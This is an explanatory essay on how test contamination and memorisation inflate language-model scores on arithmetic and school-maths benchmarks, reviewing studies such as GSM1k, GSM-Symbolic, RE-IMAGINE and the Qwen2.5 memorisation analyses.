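Synthetic items, such as sums or number sequences from a generator, can leak in four ways. They can do so even though, unlike forecasts, they have no outcome that can leak by becoming public, and often nobody had written them down before the program ran.

The simplest is that the benchmark's creators publish a fixed file, as NumericBench's did.

Publishing the program can have the same effect. A computer's "random" numbers usually come from a formula that starts from a number called the seed, so the same program with the same seed produces the same items in the same order. If the creators release the program and its seed, anyone can recreate the test set. A developer could do so by accident when running the program on its default settings to make practice material.

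The pool of possible items may also be so small that ordinary text or training data covers most of it. There are only 100 ordered sums of two single-digit numbers, and school exercises contain all of them. Keeping the seed secret does not prevent leakage in that case.

Finally, a developer may train a model on the same generator, or on another with the same rules, which is task contamination.

### How much of the pool has a model seen?

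Suppose that a pool has N equally likely items and the training data contain m random draws from it. A single draw misses a given item with probability 1 − 1/N, so all m draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/N)^m. The expected share of the pool that the model has seen is therefore

1 − (1 − 1/N)^m ≈ 1 − e^(−m/N).

Arithmetic progressions are sequences with a constant step, such as 7, 10, 13. With starts from 1 to 100 and steps from 1 to 20, there are N = 100 × 20 = 2,000 possible progressions. After m = 10,000 training draws, m/N is 5, and the expected share of progressions that have appeared in training is 1 − e^(−5), or 99.3%. A test set of 500 progressions would then contain only three or four that were not in the training data. The 10,000 training sequences would fit in a file of a few hundred kilobytes.

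| Pool | Items | Share seen after 10,000 draws | After 1 million | After 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic progressions, as above | 2,000 | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 | 10,000 | 63.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Sums of two numbers from 0 to 999 | 1 million | 1.0% | 63.2% | 100% |
| Five two-digit numbers joined by +, − or × | 478 billion | 0.000002% | 0.0002% | 0.2% |

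The last row is 90⁵ × 3⁴, because there are 90 choices for each number and three for each of the four signs. Even a billion training examples would leave almost all of these expressions unseen. But the steps inside them come from small sets. To work out 34 + 71 × 12 − 58 × 26, a model has to multiply 71 by 12, and there are only 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers to multiply. A model that had memorized every product would still have to do the steps in the right order and combine the results.

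The formula assumes that every item is equally likely, but people write 100 + 100 more often than 83 + 47. With the same number of draws, a skewed distribution leaves more of the pool unseen. A model also doesn't necessarily remember what it has seen. In Kotawala's experiment with invented market returns, a small model mostly failed to reproduce values that appeared five times in its training set, which is the average number of copies here. Unlike those returns, though, a progression can be worked out, so when training has covered the whole pool, a high score doesn't show whether the model remembered the answers or calculated them.

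Even success on unseen items may not show that a model has learned the rule. *Too Big to Think* (2025) describes a small model that correctly solved single-digit problems missing from its training data, such as 5 + 7. When the inputs ranged up to 19, it got 0% of additions and 4.75% of subtractions right. Since it had already solved single-digit sums, either this test left them out or something besides the arithmetic caused the errors. A test of only single-digit problems would have made it seem that the model had learned to add.

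### Did GPT-3 memorize its sums?

OpenAI's researchers considered this possibility in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. They tested the model on 2,000 random examples of each type of arithmetic problem. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got 100% of two-digit additions right, 80.2% of three-digit additions and 94.2% of three-digit subtractions, but only 9–10% of five-digit problems.

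The researchers then searched GPT-3's training data for the three-digit problems, in forms such as "123 + 456 =" and "123 plus 456". They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. They also noticed that the model often failed to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting to calculate the answers.

Memory of those 17 sums could account for at most 0.85 points of the 80.2% score. The search would have missed other layouts, such as sums written in columns, but it would have had to miss a great many to change the conclusion. More importantly, the paper reports no such search for two-digit sums, on which GPT-3 was perfect and the pool is a hundred times smaller. By the coverage formula, we would expect about 8,500 random draws to cover 0.85% of the three-digit pool, the share the search found, and 57% of the two-digit pool. The web also probably contains many more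 two-digit sums than three-digit ones. GPT-3's 100% on two-digit sums is therefore weaker evidence of calculation than its 80.2% on three-digit sums.

GPT-3 seems to have memorized some famous sums. *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) reports that the model correctly added 12345678 and 87654321 to get 99999999, but gave the same answer for 12345678 and 8765432, which add up to 21111110.

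In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) made a similar search for Olmo 3. Dalton looked for 98 sums of each length in about 2.6 million public records from the later stages of the model's training. The search found 76 of the two-digit sums, one of the four-digit sums and none of the six-digit sums. The four-digit match was 9999 + 1 = 10000, which people write because that particular sum interests them.

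Of the answers Olmo 3 finished, at least 97.7% were right for two-digit sums and 72.8% for six-digit sums. Dalton didn't search the pretraining data, but there are about 810 billion possible six-digit sums. No corpus could contain more than a small fraction of them, so the model must have been calculating somehow.

This doesn't show that Olmo 3 used the method taught in schools. That method produces the last digit first, so writing the answer backwards should suit a model that uses it. When Dalton asked for the digits in reverse order, accuracy across all lengths fell from 85.9% to 56.9%. The two conditions used different sums, but sampling is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Olmo 3's accuracy evidently depends on writing the digits in the usual order.

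*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) examines the internals of four open models that scored between 98.5% and 100% on simple addition and subtraction. The models handled each digit position through separate pathways, even when the tokenizer stored a number like 147 as one token. This is more like calculation than looking up whole sums.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found a link between arithmetic and memorization. They removed the components of a model's weights that were most active, relative to other text, when the model recited training passages word for word. The model then recited less, but it also got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts. Its logical reasoning and its ability to find facts in a supplied text held up. Merullo and colleagues think arithmetic depends on narrow, specialized parts of the network,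 whether or not the model has memorized the particular sums.

### Are common numbers easier?

A search for whole sums will miss any advantage that comes from familiarity with the numbers in them. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested for this with GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters and a public training corpus. They counted how often each number occurred in the corpus and calculated

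gap = accuracy on the most common tenth − accuracy on the least common tenth.

With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of multiplications right, and the gap was 77.6 percentage points. For addition, accuracy was 88.2% and the gap was 16.8 points. The model did more than 20 points better when multiplying by 24 than by 23. Neither number is rare, as even the least common numbers tested occurred millions of times.

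Razeghi and colleagues concluded that OpenAI's search was not enough to establish reasoning, but they did not claim that frequency caused the differences. Common numbers are often small or round, and multiplying by 10 is easy regardless of how often one has seen it. Converting decades to years only requires adding a zero, and with eight examples GPT-J did it almost perfectly and the gap disappeared.

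To test for causation, researchers have to change the frequencies. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, using questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. They trained small models from scratch on ordinary text mixed with synthetic comparisons. Early in training, the models tended to pick the country they had seen mentioned more often. This shortcut often works because larger countries tend to get more mentions (the correlation between the logarithms of area and mentions is 0.62), but it fails for France and Brazil because France is mentioned more often and Brazil is larger.

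When Chan and colleagues rebalanced the data so that each country appeared about equally often, the shortcut weakened and the models learned the right answers sooner. With natural frequencies, even late in training, the models did better when the correct answer was the more common name. The researchers found the same phases of learning in OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, although some phases were missing on some tasks.

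So frequency can cause errors when a model compares facts it has memorized. That doesn't show whether frequency also causes errors in multiplication, where the prompt supplies the numbers.

Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found a related bias in single digits. By Benford's law, the share of numbers in many real datasets that begin with the digit d is

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d),

which is 30.1% for 1 and 4.6% for 9. The digits in OLMo-2's training corpus fit this pattern closely. Shao and colleagues wrote test questions whose correct answers used all ten digits equally often. In the answers of Mistral-7B, an open model, the digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits, while 8 and 9 were scarce. The skew was stronger still at the first wrong digit of incorrect answers, as if the model fell back on common digits when unsure. Disabling a few neurons that favored particular digits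 corrected some of the errors.

Ni also lists the skew towards round numbers and small integers among the structural causes of poor numeracy. The choice of numbers therefore affects the score even if no item has leaked. A multiplication test built from common numbers will overstate how well a model multiplies in general.

### Generators become training environments

Generators are also useful for training, because they provide unlimited problems with answers that a program can check. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem, a program marks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, released more than 100 generators for this purpose, covering areas including arithmetic, algebra, number sequences and games. *RLVE* (2025) describes 400 training environments and gives sorting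 as an example of a task that a program does better but a model can learn from. NumericBench's ranking questions require much the same procedure as sorting.

A program can avoid generating identical problems only if its pool of possible items is very large or it checks for duplicates. With 2,000 possible items and no such check, a repeat becomes more likely than not after about 53 draws. Stojanovski and colleagues therefore rely on one of these conditions when they write that their approach prevents memorization because no two generated problems are identical.

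They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on some tasks and tested it on others.

| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | An algebra task left out of training | 5.0% | 16.7% |
| Arithmetic | An arithmetic task left out of training | 89.7% | 96.0% |
| Algorithms | Algebra | 23.8% | 52.9% |
| Algorithms | Geometry | 0.8% | 23.2% |
| Algebra | ARC (visual puzzles written as text) | 6.5% | 4.2% |
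| Algebra, arithmetic and geometry | GSM8K | 76.2% | 76.7% |
| Algebra, arithmetic and geometry | MATH (competition problems) | 48.5% | 58.2% |

Most scores rose, including those on kinds of problem the model had not practised, so it had learned more than the quirks of particular generators. But the GSM8K gain is smaller than its standard error, and a Llama model with similar training gained only 1.1 points on MATH. Some of the larger gains may also reflect better formatting, because the training gave extra reward for answers in the required form. A model that scores 0.8% on geometry may have been giving answers that the marking program couldn't read.

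Very little training data may be enough if it closely matches the test. Chan and colleagues' small models never learned to compare countries when synthetic comparisons made up 0.01% of their training data. At 0.1%, they began to learn after about 2,500 training steps, and at 1%, within the first 1,000. The synthetic comparisons had exactly the same wording as the test and covered the same countries. Since 215 countries and territories make only about 23,000 pairs, the models could have memorized many of the answers.

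### Following a rule and discovering one

Such practice counts as contamination if the benchmark is meant to test whether a model can discover an unfamiliar rule, because the model will already have learned the rule. It isn't contamination if the benchmark is meant to test whether a model can execute a known procedure, such as averaging a column, since the model still has to apply the procedure to new numbers.

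In a second experiment, Razeghi and colleagues separated the two abilities by replacing the word "plus" with the symbol "#", so that GPT-J had to infer the operation from worked examples. With 16 examples, its accuracy was 26.2%, compared with 88.6% with "plus". The sums were of the same kind, so most of the difference must have come from the model having to work out what "#" meant.

"Next number" questions combine both abilities, and they have a further problem. Consider the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8. If each number is double the one before, the next is 16. But the steps between the numbers are 1, 2 and 4, and the steps between those are 1 and 2. If that last row continues with 3, the next step is 7 and the next number is 15. Any other answer is possible too. The formula

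a(n) = 2^(n−1) + c(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4)

gives 1, 2, 4, 8 for the first four terms whatever the value of c, because one of the brackets is always zero. The fifth term is 16 + 24c. If c is 3.5, the answer is 100.

People continue 1, 2, 4, 8 with 16 because doubling is a familiar rule and seems simpler than the alternatives. A model's choice will depend on the rules it was trained on. Shao and colleagues adapted most of their questions from DeepMind's public Mathematics Dataset, and both of the sequences they print as examples follow rules about the differences between consecutive terms. In 532118, 1064232, 1596346, the difference is always 532,114. In 704, 506, 334, 188, 68, the numbers fall by 198, 172, 146 and 120, so each fall is 26 smaller than the last. A model trained heavily on such sequences might well continue 1, 2, 4, 8 with 15, while one trained on powers would answer 16. Both answers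 follow a valid rule, but only 16 would be marked correct if the benchmark's generator used doubling. Multiple-choice options, which NumericBench uses for its sequences, remove the ambiguity only if they leave out the other valid answers.

### Regenerating the items

Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer (2026) recommend generating a new test set before assessing each new model. Their benchmark, *ASyMOB*, has 35,368 university-level mathematics problems, all based on 100 original problems. One of the originals is to find the limit of (2 tan(x/2)/x)^(3/x²) as x approaches 0, which is e^(1/4). They added symbols A, B and C to this problem so that the answer became A × e^(C/4), and a program then replaced the symbols with random numbers. With 17 for A and 57 for C, the answer is 17 × e^(57/4). New versions take almost no effort to make, and the program can calculate their answers without human help.

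Generating new items makes a leaked file useless for looking up answers, and using a new secret seed stops anyone from recreating the test in advance. The evaluator has to do both for every evaluation, because a company that runs the tested model on its own servers receives the questions. A new set may be slightly harder or easier than the last, so an evaluator who wants to compare scores should also run older models on it.

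Drawing a fresh sample doesn't help when the pool is small. If a model has seen 99% of the 2,000 arithmetic progressions, about 99% of the items in a fresh sample will be familiar. The size of a pool can also be misleading. Filling A, B and C with two-digit numbers gives 729,000 versions of the limit problem, but a model that has learned the formula A × e^(C/4) can answer all of them.

Shalyt and colleagues tested how much knowing an original problem helps a model solve variants of it. They put the original problem and its answer in the prompt, then asked three models to solve the variants. On the easiest variants, where every added symbol was 1, performance rose by 2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 27% for GPT-4o and 43.5% for a version of Llama. On harder variants, the gains were 2%, 5.1% and 6.8%, respectively. They consider these gains a likely upper bound on the effect of having the original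 problems in the pretraining data. That is plausible for a single worked example, but the test doesn't cover a model trained on thousands of variants.

They acknowledge this gap and argue that such training would be good, since a model that improves on regenerated questions has gained a deeper understanding of mathematics. This is reasonable if the improvement extends beyond the generator's questions. Some of ASyMOB's variants, for instance, complicate a problem by inserting expressions equal to 1, such as sin²(x) + cos²(x). The generator uses five types of these expressions, each in an easy and a hard version. A model trained on earlier editions could learn to recognize and delete them without getting better at simplifying other expressions. Detecting this would require new expressions, not just new random numbers.

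## Does changing the numbers in a known problem expose memorisation?

Another way to test for memorisation is to change the numbers in a problem the model may have seen and ask it again. Accuracy should stay about the same if the model calculates its answers, but fall if it has memorised the old ones. Researchers have mostly tried this on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark that OpenAI published in 2021. Its problems need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

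One of the problems is about a child's toys. There are 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and a tube of bouncy balls, for a total of 62 toys. How many balls are in the tube? Subtracting the three known counts from the total gives 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14.

| Version | Change | Answer | Does remembering "14" help? | Does remembering the method help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 14 | Yes | Yes |
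| Renamed | Marbles, toy cars, puzzles and crayons replace the toys | 14 | Yes, if the model recognises the problem | Yes |
| Renumbered | 47 blocks, 36 animals, 28 rings, 231 toys in all | 120 | No | Yes |
| Irrelevant clause | Five of the rings are smaller than the others | 14 | Yes | Yes, if the model ignores the clause |
| Altered structure | Each animal wears a hat, which counts as one of the 62 toys | 6 | No | No |

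New numbers can therefore expose a remembered answer but not a remembered method.

The size of the drop also depends on how capable the model is. Suppose that a model remembers the answers to a share m of the original problems and solves any other problem with probability s. If the new versions are equally hard, then

accuracy on the originals = m + (1 − m)s

accuracy on the variants = s

drop = m(1 − s).

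A model that remembers 40% of the answers and can solve half the problems unaided will lose 20 percentage points of accuracy when the numbers change. If it can solve 95% unaided, it will lose only 2 points, or 5 if it has memorised the whole test. A small drop is therefore weak evidence that a strong model has not seen the problems.

### GSM1k, a newly written test

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), of the data company Scale AI, used entirely new problems in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write GSM1k, a test designed to match GSM8K, without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that needed a similar number of steps. Other people then solved the 2,108 new problems without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers discarded any problem whose answers disagreed. After a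 further audit, they kept 1,205 problems whose answers were about as large as GSM8K's.

GSM1k seems to have matched GSM8K well. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.83% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems. If anything, GSM1k was slightly easier, so its difficulty is unlikely to explain a lower score on it.

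The worst-affected models scored 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new test at almost every size, while GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Models that gave a higher probability to GSM8K's exact text also tended to have larger drops, which suggests that memorisation was part of the cause.

Even so, the models with large drops could solve problems they had not memorised. Phi-2's score dropped by 6%, but it still solved over half of the new problems, about as many as a Llama model more than 25 times its size. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop. Zhang and colleagues think it was good enough to solve new problems whether or not it had seen the old ones, as the formula above would predict. They doubt that Mistral removed test problems from the training data of that model alone.

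They kept GSM1k private but promised to release it by June 2025, so later models may have trained on it too.

### GSM-Symbolic and its 5,000 variants

A few months later, in *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), most of them at Apple, turned 100 of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems into templates. The names and numbers vary, but conditions keep the answer sensible, so that a number of people is always whole, for example. They generated 50 variants from each template and tested 25 models on all 5,000. They also made a set called GSM-NoOp by adding an irrelevant clause to each problem. The table shows some of their results.

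| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Change (points) | With an irrelevant clause as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | −11.6 | 11.2% |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 42.0% | 30.5% | −11.5 | 10.1% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | −7.9 | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 88.0% | 82.1% | −5.9 | 22.4% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | −3.3 | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | −0.1 | 63.1% |
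| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | +0.6 | 18.6% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | +1.5 | 66.0% |

Changing only the names made less difference than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some test problems had leaked into training data. They also drew the much broader conclusion that the language models of the time could not reason logically and instead imitated reasoning steps from their training data.

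The results for two other models look like mistakes. Gemma-7b appears to fall from 50.0% to 25.6%, and Llama3-8b appears to rise from 61.0% to 74.6%. But in both cases the score on the variants and its standard deviation are identical to those of the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Someone may have copied the figures from one row to the other.

### Could the drops be noise?

Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov objected in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2024) that Mirzadeh and colleagues' significance test treated each model's original score as exact, although a score on 100 problems is imprecise. When Ivanova and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in both scores, only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants, and one did significantly better. Two of those four results are the doubtful ones for Gemma-7b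 and Llama3-8b, and the other two are for Phi-2 and Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1.

The general decline is harder to attribute to chance. Ivanova and colleagues chose seven models that were as unrelated as possible and found that a pattern of drops as strong as the one they observed would occur by chance about 2% of the time. For a different set of seven, the figure was 4%.

They also questioned Apple's emphasis on how much scores varied. The 5,000 variants form 50 sets of 100, and Gemma2-9b's best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart. But if a model has a 79.1% chance of solving each problem, the standard deviation of its scores on sets of 100 should be

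√(100 × 0.791 × 0.209) ≈ 4.1 points.

The actual figure was 3.0, so the model was steadier than this simple calculation predicts, and the variation is not evidence of memorisation.

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that they have a different idea of reasoning, in which a true reasoner should either always solve a problem or always fail it when only the names change. Gemma2-9b did not behave this way. They concede that most of their drops are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions. They defend the claim that models are inconsistent, but a model can be inconsistent because it makes careless mistakes, without having memorised anything.

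Ivanova and colleagues had no results for individual questions, so they could not compare each original with its own variants. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models to make that comparison and found significant drops in eight. One of the eight was Llama3-8b, so its apparent improvement in Apple's results looks even more doubtful.

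### Larger numbers

A real drop may be unrelated to memorisation if the new numbers make a problem harder. Apple's template for the toy problem allows totals from 100 to 500 and between 85 and 200 bouncy balls. The original has 62 toys and 14 balls, so the template cannot produce it. Ivanova and colleagues estimated how often Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right if its reasoning were perfect. The estimate was 82.1% with Apple's ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points. These estimates cover a single template, and others may differ.

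Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered arithmetic errors as an explanation and thought them unimportant. They checked the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's answers and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. But errors accumulate, so if a problem needs four calculations, the chance of getting them all right is 0.989⁴ = 95.7% on GSM8K and 0.983⁴ = 93.4% on GSM-Symbolic. Arithmetic could then explain about 2 of the 7.9 points the model lost.

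Długosz and colleagues measured the size of the numbers in each problem as

γ = Σ log₁₀ n,

adding up over every whole number n that appears in digits. For the toy problem, γ is 5.1 in the original and 7.0 in the renumbered version above. Across the whole benchmark, the variants had significantly larger numbers than the originals. They then fitted the equation

log-odds of a correct answer = template's difficulty + β × variant + δ × γ,

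where "variant" is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a new version. The coefficient β measures the effect of being a variant once the size of the numbers has been taken into account. It was no longer significant for four of the eight models. (An effect can lose significance without disappearing, so larger numbers may not explain the whole of those four drops.)

The researchers also varied the prompt. Phi-2's drop persisted when they reworded the worked examples but disappeared when the model wrote code for a computer to run, which points to weak arithmetic. For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, a mathematics model from Mistral, the best explanation they found was patterns learned in training. But the drop in these two models occurred only with the original prompt, so sensitivity to the prompt's format could also explain it.

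A cleaner design keeps the numbers the same length. Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced each number in 100 GSM8K problems with another that had the same number of digits, then repeated the test with larger and larger numbers. To separate arithmetic errors from logical ones, they had GPT-4o translate each wrong solution into a Python program. If the program gave the right answer, the model had set up the problem correctly and only miscalculated or miscopied a number. In a manual check of 200 solutions, this method had classified 197 correctly.

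With numbers of the same length, logical errors rose by 6 points for Gemma 2 2B, 4 points for Mistral 7B and about 1 point for GPT-4o, but fell by 2 points for two other models. These modest differences are better evidence of memorisation than Apple's, because neither longer numbers nor arithmetic mistakes can account for them. But when the numbers grew to millions, Gemma 2 2B made logical errors on a further 14% of problems. Large numbers evidently cause some models to choose the wrong steps as well as miscalculate, so giving a model a calculator would not make the variants equally hard.

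### Irrelevant clauses

The most dramatic results in *GSM-Symbolic* came from adding irrelevant clauses to problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

Adding an irrelevant clause to a problem is a poor test of whether a model has memorised the answer. GPT-4o scored 94.9% on problems with new numbers and 63.1% when the problems also had an irrelevant clause. A memorised answer would have been wrong in both cases, so memorised answers cannot explain the drop. The model may have been following a familiar pattern in which every number matters, or it may have assumed that the questioner included the clause for a reason.

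*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested the second explanation. Apple had not released its problems with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones. GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered them, and accuracy fell about as much as Apple had reported. But many of the clauses were ambiguous. One added that last month the items "were on sale for €12 each", which leaves some doubt about the price to use. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of 945 clauses to be irrelevant, and on those problems accuracy fell by no more than 2 points, which was not statistically significant.

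So ambiguity probably caused much of the drop for these models. But the filter could have exaggerated the effect of ambiguity, because clauses that one language model easily recognises as irrelevant may also be easy for other models to ignore. When Claude filtered the clauses, it kept 36% of them, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%, but there was still no significant drop.

Large amounts of irrelevant text are a different kind of distraction. In *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*, Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher (2025) added encyclopedia pages, financial statements and news articles to GSM8K problems, filling up to 90% of the space available for the prompt. GPT-4o's score fell by 62.5%, but it did not fall when the researchers added a few related details instead. Each test had only 56 problems, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance. The questions and answers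 had not changed, so a failure of attention explains the drop much better than memorisation does.

### Newer models and harder problems

School arithmetic has become too easy for this kind of test. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* concludes that current models have saturated the benchmark, meaning they score close to the maximum. Changing the numbers therefore barely lowers such models' scores, even if they have memorised GSM8K.

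Hong, Wu and colleagues used harder problems in *Benchmarking LLMs’ Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions*. They wrote programs to generate five variants of each of 115 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, solved all 115 originals and 92.5% of the variants. Accuracy fell from 97.4% to 92.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini, and from 83.5% to 76.7% for GPT-4o.

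DeepSeek-R1 got about 43 of the 575 variants wrong, and at least 28 of these errors came from seven problems. For each of the seven, it solved the original but no more than one of the five variants. It may have memorised the answers to the originals. But the results would look the same if the programs that generated the variants calculated the wrong answers or made the problems much harder.

The other models' results make this a serious possibility. Each of the sixteen best models had between 4% and 10% of problems where it solved the original but almost none of the variants. If models from different companies failed on the same few problems, the variants themselves would be the most likely cause, but the published totals do not show whether they did.

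New numbers can also make the arithmetic less tidy. In one problem, the short sides of a right-angled triangle are 10 and 24, so the long side is exactly 26. In a variant, which Hong and colleagues matched for difficulty by hand, the short sides are 16 and 10, so the long side is √356, or about 18.87. However, they found no significant increase in calculation errors across their variants.

### Changing the program behind a problem

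To find out whether a model has only learned a method, an evaluator has to change the method. Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025), in *RE-IMAGINE*, automated this at Microsoft by treating each problem as a short program. The toy problem becomes

balls = total − blocks − animals − rings.

Their software changes a line of the program, and GPT-4o describes the change in words at the end of the original problem. Running the new program gives the new answer. One type of change makes an existing quantity depend on a new one, as the hats do in the altered version above. Another inserts a condition, and a third asks the model to suppose one of the numbers had been different. The software can also just replace the numbers or add an irrelevant fact.

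Most of the models scored about 95% on the original GSM8K problems. Nearly all of them lost around 10 points when only the numbers changed, and considerably more when the logic changed. Longer calculations do not explain the larger drops, because the models scored lower on altered problems that took three steps than on original problems that took seven.

The researchers inspected 50 variants of each kind and reported that 3.33% of the renumbered problems and 5% to 6.67% of those with new logic were unclear or had the wrong answer. (These percentages can't be exact, since with a sample of 50 they should be multiples of 2.) Faulty problems might account for about 3 of the 10 points models lost when the numbers changed.

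The wording may also have been unfamiliar, since school mathematics questions rarely state a fact and then revise it. Most models did much better when the prompt included examples of original problems paired with altered versions, along with the original version of the problem to be solved and the answer to that version. A model that had only memorised its answers would probably not have improved so much.

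### Searching for the hardest variants

Random variants can miss a model's weak points. In *LPDS* ("logic-preserving difficulty scaling"), Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) searched for the versions of a problem that are hardest for a model while keeping the logic the same.

They began by collecting 200 correct solutions that a model had written to variants of one template. For each solution, they averaged the model's internal activations into a single list of numbers, H. They then measured how far the activations for a new solution were from this group, using

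D = (H − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (H − μ),

where μ is the average of the 200 lists and Σ describes how they vary. A large D means that the model is responding to the new variant in an unusual way. When the researchers compared a wrong answer with a right one from Llama-3.1-8B, the wrong answer had the larger D about 80% of the time. Their search changes one name or number at a time, keeps the 16 variants with the largest D, and repeats this for 15 rounds.

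| Model | Drop from GSM8K, random variants | Drop from GSM8K, variants found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 9.7 points | 17.6 points |
| Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct | 2.2 points | 9.0 points |

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was the most robust of the seven models, losing only 2.3 points even after the search.

Mondorf and colleagues suggest data contamination as a possible cause of the drops. But the search selects variants that the model is likely to fail, and the original problems were not chosen that way, so even a model that had never seen GSM8K would do worse on the hardest variants. The results are good evidence that random sampling overstates a model's reliability. To use them as evidence of memorisation, researchers would have to run the same search on a comparable model that had not trained on GSM8K.

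### Passing the test by practising the template

A test with new numbers can miss task contamination. Apple has published the templates for GSM-Symbolic, so a developer could train a model on many versions of the toy problem. The model would then solve the renumbered version with no drop in accuracy. But if it applied the same method to the version with hats, it would answer 14 instead of 6.

Experiments on how far such practice carries over have had mixed results. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 variants of problems to which they had added one clause. It then did slightly better on other templates with one added clause, but worse on templates with two. Mondorf and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on difficult variants that it had previously got wrong, and its accuracy on templates left out of the training rose from 69.3% to 83.0%. But those templates also came from GSM-Symbolic,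 so the result does not show whether the model had improved at other kinds of problem.

Zhang and colleagues preferred newly written problems for this reason, noting that old problems with new numbers cover only a tiny part of the possible test problems. NumericBench's table questions have the same weakness, because a developer can make practice questions by combining the published wording with any company's share prices. Changing the logic, as RE-IMAGINE does, makes such practice less useful, but a developer could automate those changes too and train a model on the results.

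## Can outsiders show that a model has seen a test?

Outsiders who cannot search a model's training data have to infer from its behaviour whether it trained on a test. The best-documented attempt concerns Qwen2.5, a model family that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2024, publishing the weights but not the training data.

In reinforcement learning, a program normally marks the model's answers. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) replaced these marks with random ones, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B still scored 21.4 percentage points higher after training on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Correct marks raised its score by 29.1 points. Random marks carry no information about mathematics, so the gain must have come largely from something the model already had.

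Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen2.5 had memorised the test. They considered one alternative, that the model was good enough at mathematics to benefit from almost any training.

### Completing a half-finished question

Wu and colleagues looked for memorised problems by cutting each question short and letting the model continue. One MATH-500 problem is to find how many whole numbers n above 1 make 2^24 a perfect nth power. Given only the opening words, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question exactly, then solved it correctly. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size, continued with a different question about divisors.

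The method resembles the row-completion test for tabular data. The table shows how often each model exactly reproduced the missing text when given 80%, 60% or 40% of a problem.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 80% shown | 60% | 40% | Llama 3.1 8B, 80% shown | 60% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 65.8% | 54.6% | 39.2% | 17.8% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| AMC (83 problems) | 55.4% | 42.2% | 36.1% | 4.8% | 0% | 0% |
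| AIME 2024 (30) | 56.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math (272) | 2.9% | 0.4% | 0% | 2.2% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (100) | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |

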